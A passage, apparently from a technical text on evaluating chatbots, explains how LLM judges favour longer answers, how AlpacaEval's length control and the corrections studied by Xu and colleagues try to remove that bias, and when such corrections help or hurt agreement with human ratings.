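The protocol never reversed a human verdict. In translation, it differed from the full evaluation only by finding significant differences that the full evaluation had not. This happened on 35% of pairs even when the protocol used only human ratings, so the metrics did not cause it. The metrics' extra comparisons may explain some of the new differences in the other tasks, as Deriu and colleagues suggest. But the protocol also tests each pair after every batch, which makes it more likely to find a significant difference by chance.

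The matrix differed between pairs of systems, so Deriu and colleagues had to estimate it separately for each pair. Their model also assumes that the metric is equally reliable on easy and difficult inputs, which they recognise is unrealistic.

### Removing a known bias

If we know what causes a judge's bias, we can try to remove it without human labels. AlpacaEval's length control, for example, fits a statistical model that adds up terms for the chatbots' quality, the difference in answer length and the difficulty of the instruction. The sum is the log-odds of a win, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. The length control then sets the length term to zero. If a chatbot wins 60% of comparisons, its log-odds are 0.41. If length accounts for 0.30 of that, 0.11 remains, and the adjusted win rate is about 53%.

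It is hard to tell how much of the judge's preference is due to length. Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The long answer may be better by 1 unit with no length bias, or the two may be equally good with a length bias of 1. Any split between these extremes fits the judge's verdicts equally well. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that no number of comparisons can determine the split when every answer has its own quality and a fixed length. When they checked this on 48 sets of real judge verdicts, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split.

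AlpacaEval's model avoids the exact form of this problem because it gives each chatbot one overall quality value, while that chatbot's answers vary in length. But its length adjustment is right only if a chatbot's longer answers win more often just because they are longer. If they are also more complete, the adjustment removes real quality from the score.

Xu and colleagues measured how much this assumption matters. Their correction, which treats quality and length as unrelated, helped less as the correlation between them rose, and made results worse once the correlation passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. The correction improved results on LLMBar, a test designed to fool judges with attractive but worse answers, but worsened them on SummEval.

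The benefit also depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues wrote sets of 30 answers in which elaborate wording was unrelated to quality, and asked judges to find the best five. With the correction, Llama 3.1 8B found 82% of them instead of 50%. The correction had no effect on the strongest judges, and it reduced the share found by a simulated judge with no bias from 86% to 79%.

Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid relying on the assumption. One is to have people label at least 10 items and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with their labels. In simulations, this check never approved a harmful correction, although the sample was too small to rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. The other is to write the same content at two lengths. If the rewriting does not change the quality, any preference between the versions must come from the wording, so evaluators can measure the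 bias without human labels.

Adjusting for word count also leaves other biases in place, such as a judge's preference for its own answers, and it may not even model the length bias correctly. GPT-4o-mini always preferred an elaborate answer to a plain one with the same content, but it marked answers down for obvious padding. If people also prefer longer answers, removing all of the judge's preference for length can move its verdicts further from the true label.

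Control variates and PPI++ can guard against these mistakes because they remain unbiased whichever automatic score we use. Suppose length control raises a judge's correlation with single human ratings from 0.5 to 0.6. The reduction in the number of human ratings we need then rises from 25% to 36%. If the adjustment removes real quality differences from the score and the correlation falls to 0.4, the reduction drops to 16%, but the estimate of the system's average human rating is still unbiased.
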